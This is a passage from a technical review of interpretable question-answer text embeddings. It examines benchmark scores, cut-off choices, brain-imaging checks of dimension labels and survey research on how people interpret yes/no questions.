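| Replace answers with closeness in topic (Tang and colleagues) | Clustering | 43.61 | 44.88 |
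| The same replacement | Retrieval | 32.15 | 38.03 |

In the first row, a language model chose which questions to keep from the adapted QA-Emb list. With 7,693 questions removed and 870 left, the score was 63.71, barely different from the score with the full list. The benchmark therefore can't be used to tell whether readers misunderstand a few of the remaining questions.

Oda and colleagues built their list of questions by repeatedly splitting groups of texts into smaller ones, which produced general questions at the top levels and specific ones at the bottom. Their most detailed level has 13,914 questions, compared with 16,419 in their rebuild of CQG-MBQA, and the two scores differ by 0.01. When they randomly sampled specific questions to match the number of general ones, the two kinds performed about equally well at a cut-off of 0.3.

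Tang and colleagues report the most striking result, because they kept the same 8,855 medical questions. Their standard version trains a classifier to answer each question. The training-free version enters a 1 for the questions closest in topic to the text, whatever the right answer. On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, the standard version had a similarity score of 61.88 and the training-free version scored 75.60. Adjusting the selection for variety raised the similarity score to 79.66 and the retrieval score to 41.10. Anyone choosing by score would therefore pick the training-free version, even though its 1s don't mean yes.

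Embeddings can score well without using questions. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) describes a text by its closeness to each of 500 varied sample texts, called anchors. Its best version, which measures closeness with AnglE, scored 82.82 on the same seven similarity datasets, about five points above CQG-MBQA.

But the anchors are hard to interpret. When Tang and colleagues tried the method on the patient with lung cancer and chest pain, one of the three top-rated anchors was a horoscope for people born under Cancer. Wang and colleagues accept that their method gives up some interpretability, because closeness to a text is less direct than an answer to a question.

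A high similarity score is no reason to trust the labels in a question-answer embedding, because text-similarity benchmarks were not designed to test labels. These results are also only weak evidence against such embeddings, since people choose them for their labels.

### The effect of the cut-off

Changing the cut-off also changes the answers while the questions stay the same. Oda and colleagues tested a range of cut-offs and found that performance on similarity, clustering and retrieval peaked near 0.3, then gradually declined. At high cut-offs, specific questions get a no for almost every text, so the vectors contain little information.

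A doubtful yes can improve a similarity score even when a reader would reject it. A text with a probability of 0.35 for a question about food is probably closer to that subject than one with 0.02. A cut-off of 0.3 records the first as 1 and the second as 0, while a cut-off of 0.5 records both as 0. The warning from Oda and colleagues about low cut-offs matters because the cut-off that gives the best score may also produce a yes where people would answer no.

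The numbers are harder to interpret than they look. The extra weight that Sun and colleagues gave to errors on yes answers inflates the model's probabilities. Let p be the chance that GPT-4o-mini says yes to a text, and w the extra weight. A model that minimises the weighted error perfectly will output

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 7.5, q passes 0.5 as soon as p passes 0.12, so the default cut-off of 0.5 can record a yes for a text to which GPT-4o-mini would very probably say no. A cut-off of 0.3 corresponds to a p of about 0.05. The cut-off would have to be about 0.88 for a recorded yes to mean that GPT-4o-mini would more likely than not say yes. These figures are only a guide, because real models don't fit perfectly. They apply to the experiments of Oda and colleagues only if those experiments used the same weighting as well as the same network structure.

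Sun and colleagues suggest that users set the cut-off to suit their needs, with a high value for quick decisions and a low one for detailed analysis. But users with different cut-offs get different answers under the same label, as well as different amounts to read.

### Cognitive load

Cognitive load, the papers' measure of interpretability, is the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts in a pair, and it also does not depend on what the questions mean. Sun and colleagues adapted it from earlier work that counted the visual chunks a person must take in to understand an explanation. On the similarity datasets, it averaged 449 for CQG-MBQA, 1,467 for the adapted QA-Emb, and 6 for a simple embedding that records which words or parts of words a text contains.

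Even 449 questions is a lot to read for one pair of texts. The count doesn't depend on the questions' content, so shuffling all 9,614 labels would not change the cognitive load of any pair. Raising the cut-off until every answer was no would reduce the load to zero, the best possible value, but the embedding would then contain no information.

Cognitive load also leaves out questions on which two texts differ, although readers often want to know about these differences. Sun and colleagues' main published example depends on such questions.

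### Two studies of chocolate

The example compares the titles of two medical studies. One is the cocoa study mentioned earlier, a randomised trial in which cocoa flavanols (a group of plant compounds) improved mental function, blood pressure and metabolism in elderly people. In the other, eating dark chocolate for 15 days lowered blood pressure and improved the response to insulin in people with high blood pressure and poor glucose tolerance.

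Sun and colleagues list nine questions. Both studies get a yes for five of them, including whether the content relates to personal health. They differ on the other four:

| Question | Cocoa trial | Dark chocolate study |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a focus on the effects of a specific disease or disorder? | no | yes |
| Is the research aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions? | yes | no |
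| Is there a discussion on the role of food in human health? | no | yes |
| Is there an emphasis on the importance of variables? | yes | no |

Many readers would answer yes to the question about food, because cocoa is a food and the trial measured its effects on health. A reader could defend the no by arguing that the trial tested a group of compounds, as a drug trial would, whereas the other study tested chocolate that people ate. By that rule, both answers in the row are correct.

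The model may also have simply made a mistake. One answer can't settle which explanation is right, but answers about similar texts could. If the model also answered no for trials of green tea extract and fish oil capsules, and yes for studies of people drinking tea and eating fish, it would probably be following the narrower rule. A reader would need to know this to interpret the dimension correctly, because someone who saw only the question would assume that it covered the cocoa trial.

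The yes for neurological conditions is open to the earlier objection that ageing is not a neurological condition. A reader might still accept it because research into mental decline helps doctors understand dementia. The same model also gives a no for focus on a specific disease. The two answers are consistent only if "neurological conditions" includes ordinary decline in old age.

The dark chocolate study's "yes" on whether it focuses on the effects of a disease is also debatable. The participants had medical conditions, but the title describes the effects of chocolate on them, so a strict reader would answer "no". It is hard to guess why the two studies got different answers on the importance of variables, since both measured several.

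Sun and colleagues discuss the neurological question as an example of a subtle difference that their system captures, and conclude that the model predicts the answers accurately. They don't comment on the answer about food.

That answer would matter to someone using the embedding to find out what the two studies have in common. The explanation is the list of questions answered yes for both studies, and the question about the role of food in health is not on it, even though one study is about cocoa and the other about chocolate.

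Changing one answer would hardly affect a benchmark score. For yes/no vectors, cosine similarity is the number of shared yeses divided by the square root of the product of the two texts' yes counts. On these nine questions, each study has seven yeses and they share five, so the similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. Changing the cocoa trial's answer about food to yes raises the similarity to 6/√56, or 0.80.

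Now suppose each study has 700 yeses across all 9,614 questions, and the studies share 449 of them. The same change raises the similarity from 0.641 to 0.642.

### Whether anyone tested readers

Oda and colleagues try to make embeddings easier to read by showing readers fewer questions. When two texts share a yes to a specific question, the reader sees a related general question instead. The vectors don't change, so the benchmark score can't either, however well the general question fits.

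The researchers checked whether the specific questions implied their general replacements, using a language model that estimates whether one statement implies another. For many pairs of levels, the model classified more than 67% of the specific questions as implying their replacements, though many others may not. In one example, a question about whether information appears "in a clinical or educational context" is replaced by one about whether the article discusses physical or anatomical concepts. A geometry lesson would get a yes for the first question but a no for the second.

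The same example includes the search query "what level is blood pressure too low". The model outputs "yes" when asked whether this query is likely to be used in academic settings or coursework. Some readers might agree, since a nursing student could have typed it, but many would not.

Oda and colleagues suggest that yes/no vectors leave less room for differing interpretations than dense ones, and they have a point about the values. A 1 means yes, whereas people could disagree about what a closeness of 0.497 to a horoscope means. But the question itself is still open to interpretation. Two readers who know that the cocoa trial has a 0 for the role of food in health can disagree about which other studies would get a 0.

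None of the four papers on question-answer embeddings (Benara et al., Sun et al., Tang et al. and Oda et al.) reports a test that compared readers' own answers to the questions with the embedding, dimension by dimension. Benara et al. came closest by checking their answerers on 54 labelled datasets, but these used different questions and mostly much longer texts. Tang et al. note that researchers, clinicians and policy analysts may need different things from an interpretable embedding, and leave testing in clinical work for later. Oda et al. inspected only a sample of their questions and call for a more comprehensive human evaluation.

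*HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 embedding models on tasks used to benchmark embeddings. On one sentence-similarity dataset, people scored 91.2% and the best model 92.0%. On naming the emotion in social media posts, people scored only 45.8%, against 87.1% for the best model. The human annotators often disagreed about the emotions (kappa of 0.39), which *HUME* attributes to posts with ambiguous or mixed feelings.

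The study shows that a model can match a dataset's labels far better than people do when people disagree about the answer. A high score on such a task is evidence that the model has learned the dataset's conventions for labelling emotions, which a particular reader may not share. The study doesn't show how people would interpret a single dimension, because the participants judged whole texts.

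## Brain-imaging tests of what the dimensions track

Neuroscientists have long known that some brain regions respond to places and others to faces or bodies. Researchers can therefore check a dimension's label against findings that no language model produced, which text benchmarks don't allow. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough set of such checks, on a successor to QA-Emb that uses only 35 questions.

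### From 606 questions to 35

Singh and colleagues treat each question as a theory about the brain. For example, they turn the theory that some areas respond selectively to language about time into the question "Does the input mention time?" They wrote many questions by hand and had GPT-4 write more, partly from phrases in the training stories, for a total of 606. The rest of the method follows QA-Emb, again with 20 hours of stories and three listeners.

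The researchers cut the list to 35 questions with stability selection. This method usually fits a regression such as the elastic net to many random portions of the training data and keeps the features selected in most of them. A question that helps only by chance in one portion tends to drop out, but a question that the answerer consistently interprets oddly can remain, as it can with the elastic net.

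The resulting model, QA-35, had an average test correlation of 0.097 in the three listeners, about 0.012 (13.9%) higher than Eng1000's best score. Across these three people and five others whose data were not used to select the questions, it scored 12.0% higher than a model built on LLaMA's internal features. With only 75 minutes of training data per person, it scored 43.4% higher than the best alternative.

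Nastase, whose review of the study appeared in April 2026, likes the work but doubts that these leads mean much. He would accept that QA-35 performs about as well as LLaMA and is easier to interpret, but he objects to the suggestion that it performs better because it is interpretable. No reply or revised version of the study seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

One of his objections is that the lead varies from person to person. LLaMA scores clearly higher in one of the three original listeners. QA-35 scores higher in the other two, but in one of them its advantage disappears when the comparison covers all voxels. To save computation, Singh and colleagues fitted their models to 100 principal components, which are weighted combinations of voxels that capture the largest shared variations. Nastase suspects that this gives an advantage to a model with few dimensions.

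He also points out that LLaMA received only ten words of context, to match the input for the questions. In a related study of the same three people, described below, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters averaged 0.132. The two studies fitted their models differently, so 0.097 and 0.132 are only roughly comparable.

As a control, Nastase proposes reducing LLaMA's features to 35 dimensions with the same selection procedure and comparing the scores. If the two small models did equally well with little training data, the number of dimensions would explain the advantage, rather than the plain-language labels.

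*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) makes that explanation more plausible. Finn looked for the few directions in a language model's embedding that best predict brain responses. In three datasets, the number of directions needed to recover the full prediction score was only 1–3% of the number of dimensions in the embedding. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that would be about 40 to 120 directions, none of which is defined by a question. The result shows that a compact model can predict well without readable dimensions. It isn't quite the control that Nastase wants, because the small model only had to equal the large one.

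### Reading the maps

QA-35 has one weight per question for each voxel. Colouring every voxel by its weight for a single question gives a map of the cortex, which Singh and colleagues interpret as showing which areas are selective for the question's topic. The map for "Does the input mention a specific location?" has high weights in three regions that earlier studies linked to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Questions about touch have high weights in the supramarginal gyrus, which helps process bodily sensation.

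Other maps are harder to interpret. Nastase asks what it could mean that visual areas have positive weights for a question about reflection or introspection, although the participants were only listening. Perhaps people picture a scene while a narrator looks back on it, or perhaps reflective passages differ from others in some way that the remaining 34 questions miss and the weight makes up for it, which would produce the same map.

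Nastase connects this problem to the remixing argument, because the 35 questions are only one of many equivalent sets of features. He argues that the questions are convenient for the experimenter, but that this is no reason to think the brain divides up language the same way. Some voxels may well be more active when a story describes a journey, but the word "journey" may still not explain what they do.

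Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, found the best of the 606 questions for each voxel. Models using only that question had an average test correlation of 0.056, against 0.104 for the full model, which did better in 79% of voxels. Most voxels therefore respond to several things, and a map for one question shows only part of what they respond to.

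### Comparison with published maps

Singh and colleagues first tested their interpretation of the maps against Neurosynth, an automated summary of published fMRI research. Neurosynth collects the brain coordinates reported in papers, tags them with keywords from the abstracts, and tests how strongly each voxel is associated with each keyword. The researchers searched the keywords by hand and found a plausible match for 27 of the 35 questions. They then compared each matched pair of maps across the 10% of voxels that QA-35 predicted best.

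The average correlation was 0.17, and 26 of the 27 correlations were positive. This result is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001), and because the Neurosynth maps come from other laboratories, it is evidence that many labels are roughly right.

The agreement is loose, however. A correlation of 0.17 means that one map accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Singh and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch to the keywords. Neurosynth's "time", for instance, may come from experiments in which people judge intervals or tap to a beat, whereas the question is about whether a text mentions time. A better keyword would probably raise the correlation. But this also makes it hard for a label to fail the check, because a low correlation alone doesn't show whether the label is misleading, the keyword is poor or the data are noisy.

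The check also could not distinguish the two readers' rules. Anna and Ben would both choose "place" as the keyword for the location question, so both would get the same keyword map, which contains no information about kitchens or a mother's house.

### Stories written for each question

A stronger check is generative causal testing, which Antonello and colleagues introduced. Researchers change the text and measure the brain's response, instead of relying on what the original stories contained. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*.

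In its original form, the method works as follows:

1. An encoding model built on LLaMA predicts a voxel's response to a large catalogue of short phrases.
2. GPT-4 summarises the phrases with the highest predictions in a label such as "food preparation".
3. GPT-4 writes a story in which each paragraph centres on the label of a different voxel.
4. A participant reads the story in the scanner, and the researchers compare the voxel's response during its own paragraph with its average response during the others.

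Singh and colleagues skipped the first two steps and used their questions as the themes. They produced two hours of stories in which each paragraph emphasised one question, and tested them on one participant. For some questions, they reused recordings from the earlier study that had a reasonably similar theme. They then averaged the brain's response to each question's paragraphs and compared the resulting map with the weights in QA-35.

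Across the whole cortex, the mean correlation was 0.16, and 33 of the 35 correlations were positive. In the 943 best-predicted voxels, about 1% of the total, the mean rose to 0.43, and eight of the 35 questions had a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests.

The whole-cortex figure could be low even if every label were perfect. Two hours of stories leaves only three or four minutes per question, which is very little for fMRI. The two maps also measure different things. A weight in QA-35 is one question's contribution alongside 34 others, whereas the brain's response to a paragraph about locations also reflects the travel, buildings and scenery that such a paragraph tends to mention.

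### Who writes the stories and who checks them

Antonello and colleagues use GPT-4 to write the paragraphs. Their standard prompt requires each paragraph to be about the theme and contain several words related to it. To check the fit, they use a language model to judge what fraction of the three-word sequences in a paragraph are relevant to the theme. They also check that the encoding model predicts a higher response to each paragraph in its target voxel. They describe no check by human readers.

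Language models helped write the questions, answered them, wrote the stories and judged the fit. This hardly matters for a theme such as food preparation, because anyone can recognise a paragraph about chopping onions. It matters more when the boundary is unclear, as with cultural references. If the models all applied the same unusual standard for what counts as a cultural reference, the stories would contain references of that kind, and the maps could agree without any reader noticing the difference.

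Scores for how well each paragraph fit its theme also didn't predict the size of the brain's response, with an average correlation of −0.05. Antonello and colleagues conclude that poorly matched paragraphs don't explain the failures, which is reasonable, since nearly all the paragraphs matched their themes strongly.

The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. The response to the matching paragraph was higher in 41 of the 51 voxels, but not in the other 10. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations. The table shows some of the results for the participant who read the most stories, alongside the rise that the encoding model predicted.

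| Theme of the paragraph | Predicted rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| Birthdays | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| Emotion | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |

The researchers had chosen these voxels because the encoding model predicted them well on ordinary stories. Yet the voxel labelled "surprise" responded slightly less to paragraphs about surprise than to other paragraphs. Some of these results may be noise, but Antonello and colleagues blame most failures on the encoding models, and say that a high test score doesn't guarantee an accurate model. Similar predictions for a voxel from two encoding models, built on different language models, were a better guide than the test score. These labels summarise phrases instead of coming from yes/no questions, but the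 failures show that a well-predicted voxel can have the wrong label.

### When a successful test leaves the label open

Antonello and colleagues write in the paper that a different encoding model could lead to a different explanation that might be equally valid. This is more careful than the post by Microsoft Research, which claims that a region "lights up only if the explanation is right".

The birthday label passed the test, because paragraphs about birthdays raised the response of its voxel. But the researchers find it implausible that part of the cortex specialises in birthdays, and suspect that the voxel responds to something more general, such as social gatherings. The experiment couldn't separate the two, because a paragraph about a birthday party is also about a social gathering. In *From Activation to Causality*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues describe the same problem with images,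 where a region may respond strongly to pictures of a concept because of something else that tends to appear with it. They generate controlled images to test the concept more precisely.

Comparing whole maps doesn't separate neighbouring labels well either. Antonello and colleagues compared their story maps with the Eng1000 weights for the closest available word. In one participant, the weights for "place" correlated at 0.268 with the response to paragraphs about locations and at 0.258 with the response to paragraphs about directions.

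Better-designed stories can separate some of these labels. In one participant, stories written for any one of the three place regions also activated the other two. The researchers therefore looked for themes that would activate one region more than the others, and told GPT-4 to leave out competing content. Stories with many location names but no directions selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex. The theme that singled out the parahippocampal place area was "unappetizing foods", which describes a difference between that region and the other two rather than what a place region does.

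The result for location names affects how to interpret the location question in QA-35. The answer can be yes for a text that names Vienna or one that describes a particular kitchen. If the retrosplenial cortex responds mainly to names, a high weight for the question there may depend mostly on the texts with names, and it would be wrong to assume the weight also applies to descriptions like that of the kitchen.

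The prompts also show how easily a passing example can set a category's boundary. To keep place names out of the stories for the other two regions, the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid "specific location names" and gave "New York" and "Europe" as examples. Someone who thinks a continent is too large to be a specific location would not have included "Europe".

### Themed stories contain mostly clear cases

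A writer asked for a paragraph about locations that uses several related words will fill it with cities, streets and landmarks. A less clear case, such as "lunch at my mother's", may appear but won't dominate. Antonello and colleagues note that their paragraphs, which exaggerate the clear cases, are so dense with the theme that they fall partly outside the range of the encoding model's training data, and some predictions are more than ten standard deviations from the average.

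In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the weight under the answerer's rule ranged from 0.40 to 0.95, depending on the response to borderline texts. A test with a themed story compares only the clear texts, so it would show a difference of 1 in every case. It would confirm that the region responds to locations, but not show how it responds to borderline texts.

The researchers also average the response over a whole paragraph, so even if a few borderline phrases did appear, the clear ones would hide their effect.

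Researchers could use the same method for the separate test of borderline texts suggested earlier. They could generate one set of paragraphs about unnamed kitchens and relatives' houses, another about named cities and a third with no locations, then compare the brain responses. Antonello and colleagues have shown that GPT-4 can follow such restrictions. In one experiment, it wrote stories that mentioned relationships but excluded dialogue and introspection, which usually accompany them. The brain maps for these separated themes differed from one another but were fairly consistent between participants.

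Human readers would have to sort the paragraphs first, because a language model's judgement of what is borderline is part of what needs testing.

### Agreement across people and recording methods

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the maps were consistent between participants. For each person, they averaged the other two people's weights, aligned them to that person's brain, and compared the result with that person's own map. The mean correlation was 0.30, and the correlations were significant for every question. They were among the highest for questions about communication and visual experience.

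This makes it unlikely that the maps are noise, but it is much weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because all three models used the same answers about the same stories. If the answerer counted every kitchen as a specific location, those answers were in the data for all three people, and any effect on the weights could recur in each brain. Unlabelled dimensions can also be consistent across people. Finn found that the directions that best predicted brain responses also worked for participants whose data had not been used to find them.

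Singh and colleagues ran a further check on recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine other people, who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. Electrodes track brain activity much faster than fMRI does, so the researchers generated answers to each question at three timescales: the single word, 1.5 seconds of context and three seconds of context. This gave 105 features. For the maps, they averaged the weights over the three timescales.

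The questions kept the same wording while the texts became much shorter, which makes the labels harder to interpret. A reader can say whether a sentence describes a journey, but it is unclear what the same question means for the single word "left". Many more answers are likely to be borderline for such short texts, and the averaged weight mixes them with answers about longer passages.

On average, the electrode maps correlated with the fMRI maps more than expected by chance (p = 0.0008). For a few questions, including those about journeys and visual scenes, the correlation was negative. Singh and colleagues suggest that too few electrodes covered the relevant areas, and Nastase adds that a single podcast may not represent these topics well.

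The prediction scores for the electrodes are less favourable than the study's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the 35 questions beat existing models on both kinds of data. But the model that did well on the electrodes also included features of the sound itself, and at many time lags it roughly matched the language model GPT-2 XL. Nastase points out that the questions alone were among the weakest models tested. These weaker scores are not evidence that the labels are wrong, however.

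One group of electrodes had high weights for the question "Does the input include dialogue?" Most of them were near the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. Narrators often change their voice when they quote someone, so the high weights could reflect a response to that change rather than to conversation itself. The sound features in the model should account for some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

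### What the experts rated

The only check that involved people reading the questions was an anonymous survey, which Singh and colleagues sent to four mailing lists and which received 12 responses. Participants rated from one to five how important each of the 35 questions was for predicting brain responses to language. The researchers ranked the questions by average rating and compared that ranking with one based on how well each question predicted brain responses by itself.

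The correlation was 0.31 (p = 0.071), which is not significant at the usual threshold. With 35 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.58, so the experts' ratings may have been fairly good or useless.

Even a perfect correlation would have shown only that experts can guess which questions predict well, because they rated each question's importance and were not asked about its meaning. Two experts could both give the location question a five and still disagree about how to answer it for every borderline text.

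Questions about technical terminology and cultural references predicted better than the experts had expected. Singh and colleagues suggest that these topics are abstract and don't correspond to well-known theories of the cortex. But the experts rated the questions as they understood them, while the scores came from the language models' answers. If the models counted ordinary words such as "mortgage" or "software" as technical terminology, the experts were rating a narrower category than the one that predicted well. The survey could have tested this by also asking the experts to answer the questions for a few dozen fragments.

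Singh and colleagues recognise that their interpretation depends on the language model answering questions faithfully. They list the model's ability to do so as one of the method's two main limitations, evaluate that ability separately, and expect the limitation to matter less as models improve. Better models should make fewer mistakes about clear cases, but borderline texts have no agreed answer.

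### Reconstructing images with 214 questions

Researchers have also used yes/no questions in the opposite direction, to work out from brain activity what a person saw. *Bridging Brains and Concepts* (Cammarota, Ferrante and Toschi, 2025) describes images by the answers to 214 questions, such as "Is there a person?" and "Is it outdoors?" One ridge regression predicts the answers from a person's voxels. Another converts the predicted answers into CLIP embeddings, the unlabelled vectors that BrainDiffuser, an existing system, uses to reconstruct the image.

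Forcing all the information through the questions lowered a standard measure of similarity between the reconstructed and original images by no more than 4% in the four participants. The weight maps for individual questions also matched brain regions known to respond to faces, bodies, places and words.

The small loss shows that the 214 answers together retain most of the information the system needs. It is weak evidence about any single answer, because the remixing argument applies here too. If someone replaced the 214 columns with an invertible mixture of them, the first regression would predict the mixture, and the second, if it had no penalty, would undo the mixing and produce the same images.

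The maps are better evidence, but they can mislead. In a model that predicts answers from voxels, a voxel that doesn't respond to faces can still get a large weight if it helps cancel noise in voxels that do. A close match with known face regions makes this less of a worry for the question about faces, and suggests the label is right for ordinary photographs of faces. It doesn't show whether a statue counts as a person or a covered market counts as outdoors.

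## How differently people read the same question

Checking a dimension against "the human reading" of its question assumes that people all read the question the same way. Psychologists and survey researchers tested that assumption long before question-answer embeddings existed, by asking many people the same question and sometimes asking the same person twice.

### Everyday categories

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether the item belonged to the category. Each student answered in two separate sessions. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale up to 10.

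The students agreed about typical members of a category, such as a chair for furniture, and about unrelated items, such as a cucumber. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers from one session to the next.

In one category, at most 5% of answers went against the majority for the five items with typicality ratings above 8.5. For the twelve items rated between 6.4 and 8.3, that share ranged from 13% to 47%. Those twelve ratings are still well above the middle of the scale, so people can find an item fairly typical of a category but disagree about whether it belongs.

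If a share p of people say yes, the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer is

p² + (1 − p)²

Two people agree about 90% of the time when the minority is 5%, 62.5% of the time when it is 25%, and about half the time when it is 47%.

According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, the psychologist James Hampton found no obvious break between members and non-members of categories such as kitchen utensils and vegetables. People narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, while narrowly rejecting sponges as kitchen utensils and tomatoes as vegetables.

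A reader's rule is supposed to assign an answer to every text, but a reader's answers can change between sessions. A person who says yes to bookends in one session and no in the next has no settled rule for bookends, so an answerer has no stable reading to match.

Typicality also doesn't perfectly predict where people will disagree. Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that typicality predicted the chance of a yes well, but with systematic exceptions. He traced some of them to unfamiliar items and to associations unrelated to membership. The sentence "We forgot our passports" could be a similar exception for the location question. People might rate it as close to the topic because it strongly suggests travel, but it mentions no place.

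### Counting the versions of a concept

People may disagree because they have different concepts, or only because they answer carelessly. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked participants each question twice to separate the two. If everyone had the same concept and the same chance of saying yes to each question, two people would agree about as often as one person gives the same answer twice. Much lower agreement between people suggests a real difference, although people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

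The researchers recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person the name of one of ten animals or ten American politicians. Each person then compared that name with 36 pairs of others. Someone given "finch", for example, chose whether a whale or a penguin was more similar to a finch. When asked again, people made the same choice 88% of the time.

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The 33% can't simply be the share of matching answers, because with only two options, average agreement in a large group can't fall much below 50%, even if everyone guesses.

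Their main analysis doesn't depend on it. They sorted people into groups with a statistical model that prefers few groups, adds another only if it explains the answers much better, and allows for people's inconsistency. The model found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many more versions of each concept exist in the wider population, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. Its basic form is

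S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂)

where S_obs is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. Many one-person groups are a sign that a larger sample would turn up more. If 90 people formed ten groups, of which four had one member and two had two, the estimate would be about 14. With a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues estimated between about 5 and 50 versions per word.

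Rare versions make little practical difference, so the chance that two random people share a version is more informative. It was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

These results are weaker evidence about yes/no questions than they seem. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still identify the same birds as finches. They would then give identical answers to "Does the text mention a finch?" even though their concepts measurably differ.

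In a second experiment, closer to a question-answer embedding, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people yes/no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", using 105 adjectives for the animals and 105 for the politicians. When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 86% of the time, and the model again found several groups for every word. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Most also agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they split over whether he is interesting.

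Marti and colleagues acknowledge that such splits may come from different meanings of "graceful" rather than different concepts of a seal. This possibility is a problem for a study of animal concepts, but it makes the result more relevant to embeddings, because many dimensions depend on words like "graceful" that people must judge by their own standards.

### A question without an interviewer

Survey researchers care about these differences because they want every respondent to answer the same question. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, give the example of a babysitter who is asked whether she had more than one job last week. She works for several families and wonders whether that counts as one job or more. The official definition counts it as one, but in a strictly standardised interview the interviewer is not allowed to tell her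 so, and can only repeat the question or encourage her to interpret it herself.

Conrad and Schober write that this practice rests on the belief that words carry the meaning, and that identical wording therefore guarantees an identical question. Question-answer embeddings depend on the same assumption. The answerer and a later reader are given the same words, and neither can ask the other what those words cover.

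Schober and Conrad tested the effects of this rule in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. They describe the design in *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau conducted 43 telephone interviews using 12 questions from government surveys on jobs, housing and purchases. Respondents answered about fictional people and homes, using floor plans, receipts and short written descriptions, so the researchers knew the right answers under the official definitions.

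Half of the cases were straightforward and half were complicated. For a question about how many half bathrooms a house has, the straightforward floor plan included a room with a toilet and a sink. The complicated one had a room with a single fixture, which doesn't officially count because a half bathroom needs two. Half of the interviewers only read out the questions, and the others could also explain the terms.

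| Type of case | Correct, question read verbatim | Correct, interviewer could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 97% | 98% |
| Complicated | 28% | 87% |

The respondents were clearly competent, since they got nearly all the straightforward cases right. They also had all the facts about the room with one fixture, but they did not have the survey's rule for counting it.

"Correct" here means matching the official definition, so the 28% doesn't measure how often respondents agreed with one another. On a yes/no question, a 28% match would mean that the other 72% all gave the same unofficial answer. Some of the questions asked for a number, so the level of agreement across the whole experiment can't be worked out this way. But the yes/no case points to a separate way of misreading a dimension. Readers could agree almost completely and still be wrong about the answerer's rule, and comparing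 them only with each other would miss the error.

The researchers made half of the cases complicated on purpose, and complicated cases may be far less common in real life. The telephone study from 2000 gives a rough idea of how common they are. Interviewers asked 227 people across the United States ten questions about their own homes and purchases, and about a week later a different interviewer asked them the same questions. The second interviewer read the questions verbatim to about half of the people and could explain terms to the rest.

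In *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today’s and Tomorrow’s Surveys*, Conrad and Schober report that 11% of answers changed between two interviews when interviewers read the questions verbatim both times, and 22% changed when the second interview included explanations. With explanations, the purchases people added or omitted also fitted the official definitions better. They take the difference between the two rates to mean that about 11% of answers involved a complicated case. All ten questions had been pretested, and they covered ordinary topics such as bedrooms and furniture.

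This figure is close to the 15% of borderline texts in the earlier invented example, but it applies only to those ten questions. A question about whether a text mentions a number would probably have fewer borderline cases, and one about whether the text is introspective would have more.

### Different readings, same answer

Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad began reporting in 2000 on how people interpreted a question that seems clear: "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Some people counted marijuana, pipes or cigars. Others left out cigarettes they had only taken a puff from or had not bought themselves.

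The question about 100 cigarettes comes first in a long-running US survey on tobacco and determines whether the later questions treat someone as a smoker. In a version of the study with 125 people, which Conrad and Schober summarise, respondents first gave a telephone interview, then filled in a questionnaire about what they had taken the terms to mean, and finally answered the survey again with definitions next to the questions. Differences in how people interpreted the first question led to 10% of respondents getting the wrong later questions. In 131 interviews reported in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad, 2018), 12% of people changed their answer about the 100 cigarettes once they had a definition.

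Many differences in interpretation had no effect on the answer. Across the survey, people's interpretation differed from the official one on at least one point 59% of the time, but they gave an unreliable answer in only 45% of those cases. Multiplying these rates suggests that people had both a different interpretation and an unreliable answer in roughly a quarter of all cases. Some of those answers might have changed without any explanation, as 11% did in the telephone study.

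Someone who has never smoked anything will say no whether or not cigars count, and someone who smokes a pack a day will say yes under any of these interpretations. The interpretation changes the answer only for people whose smoking history falls between these two, such as a person who has smoked 60 cigarettes and 80 cigars.

Readers of an embedding may likewise seem to agree with the answerer about what counts as a "specific location" until someone applies the embedding to a collection with many borderline cases, such as kitchens and relatives' houses.

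High overall agreement can hide such a problem. *Validity of Internet-Based Longitudinal Study Data* describes an internet-based study of dogs in which researchers visited 41 households that had answered the question "Does anybody in the household smoke?" The recorded answer matched what the researchers found in 36 households (88%), but the records had identified only three of the seven households that included a smoker.

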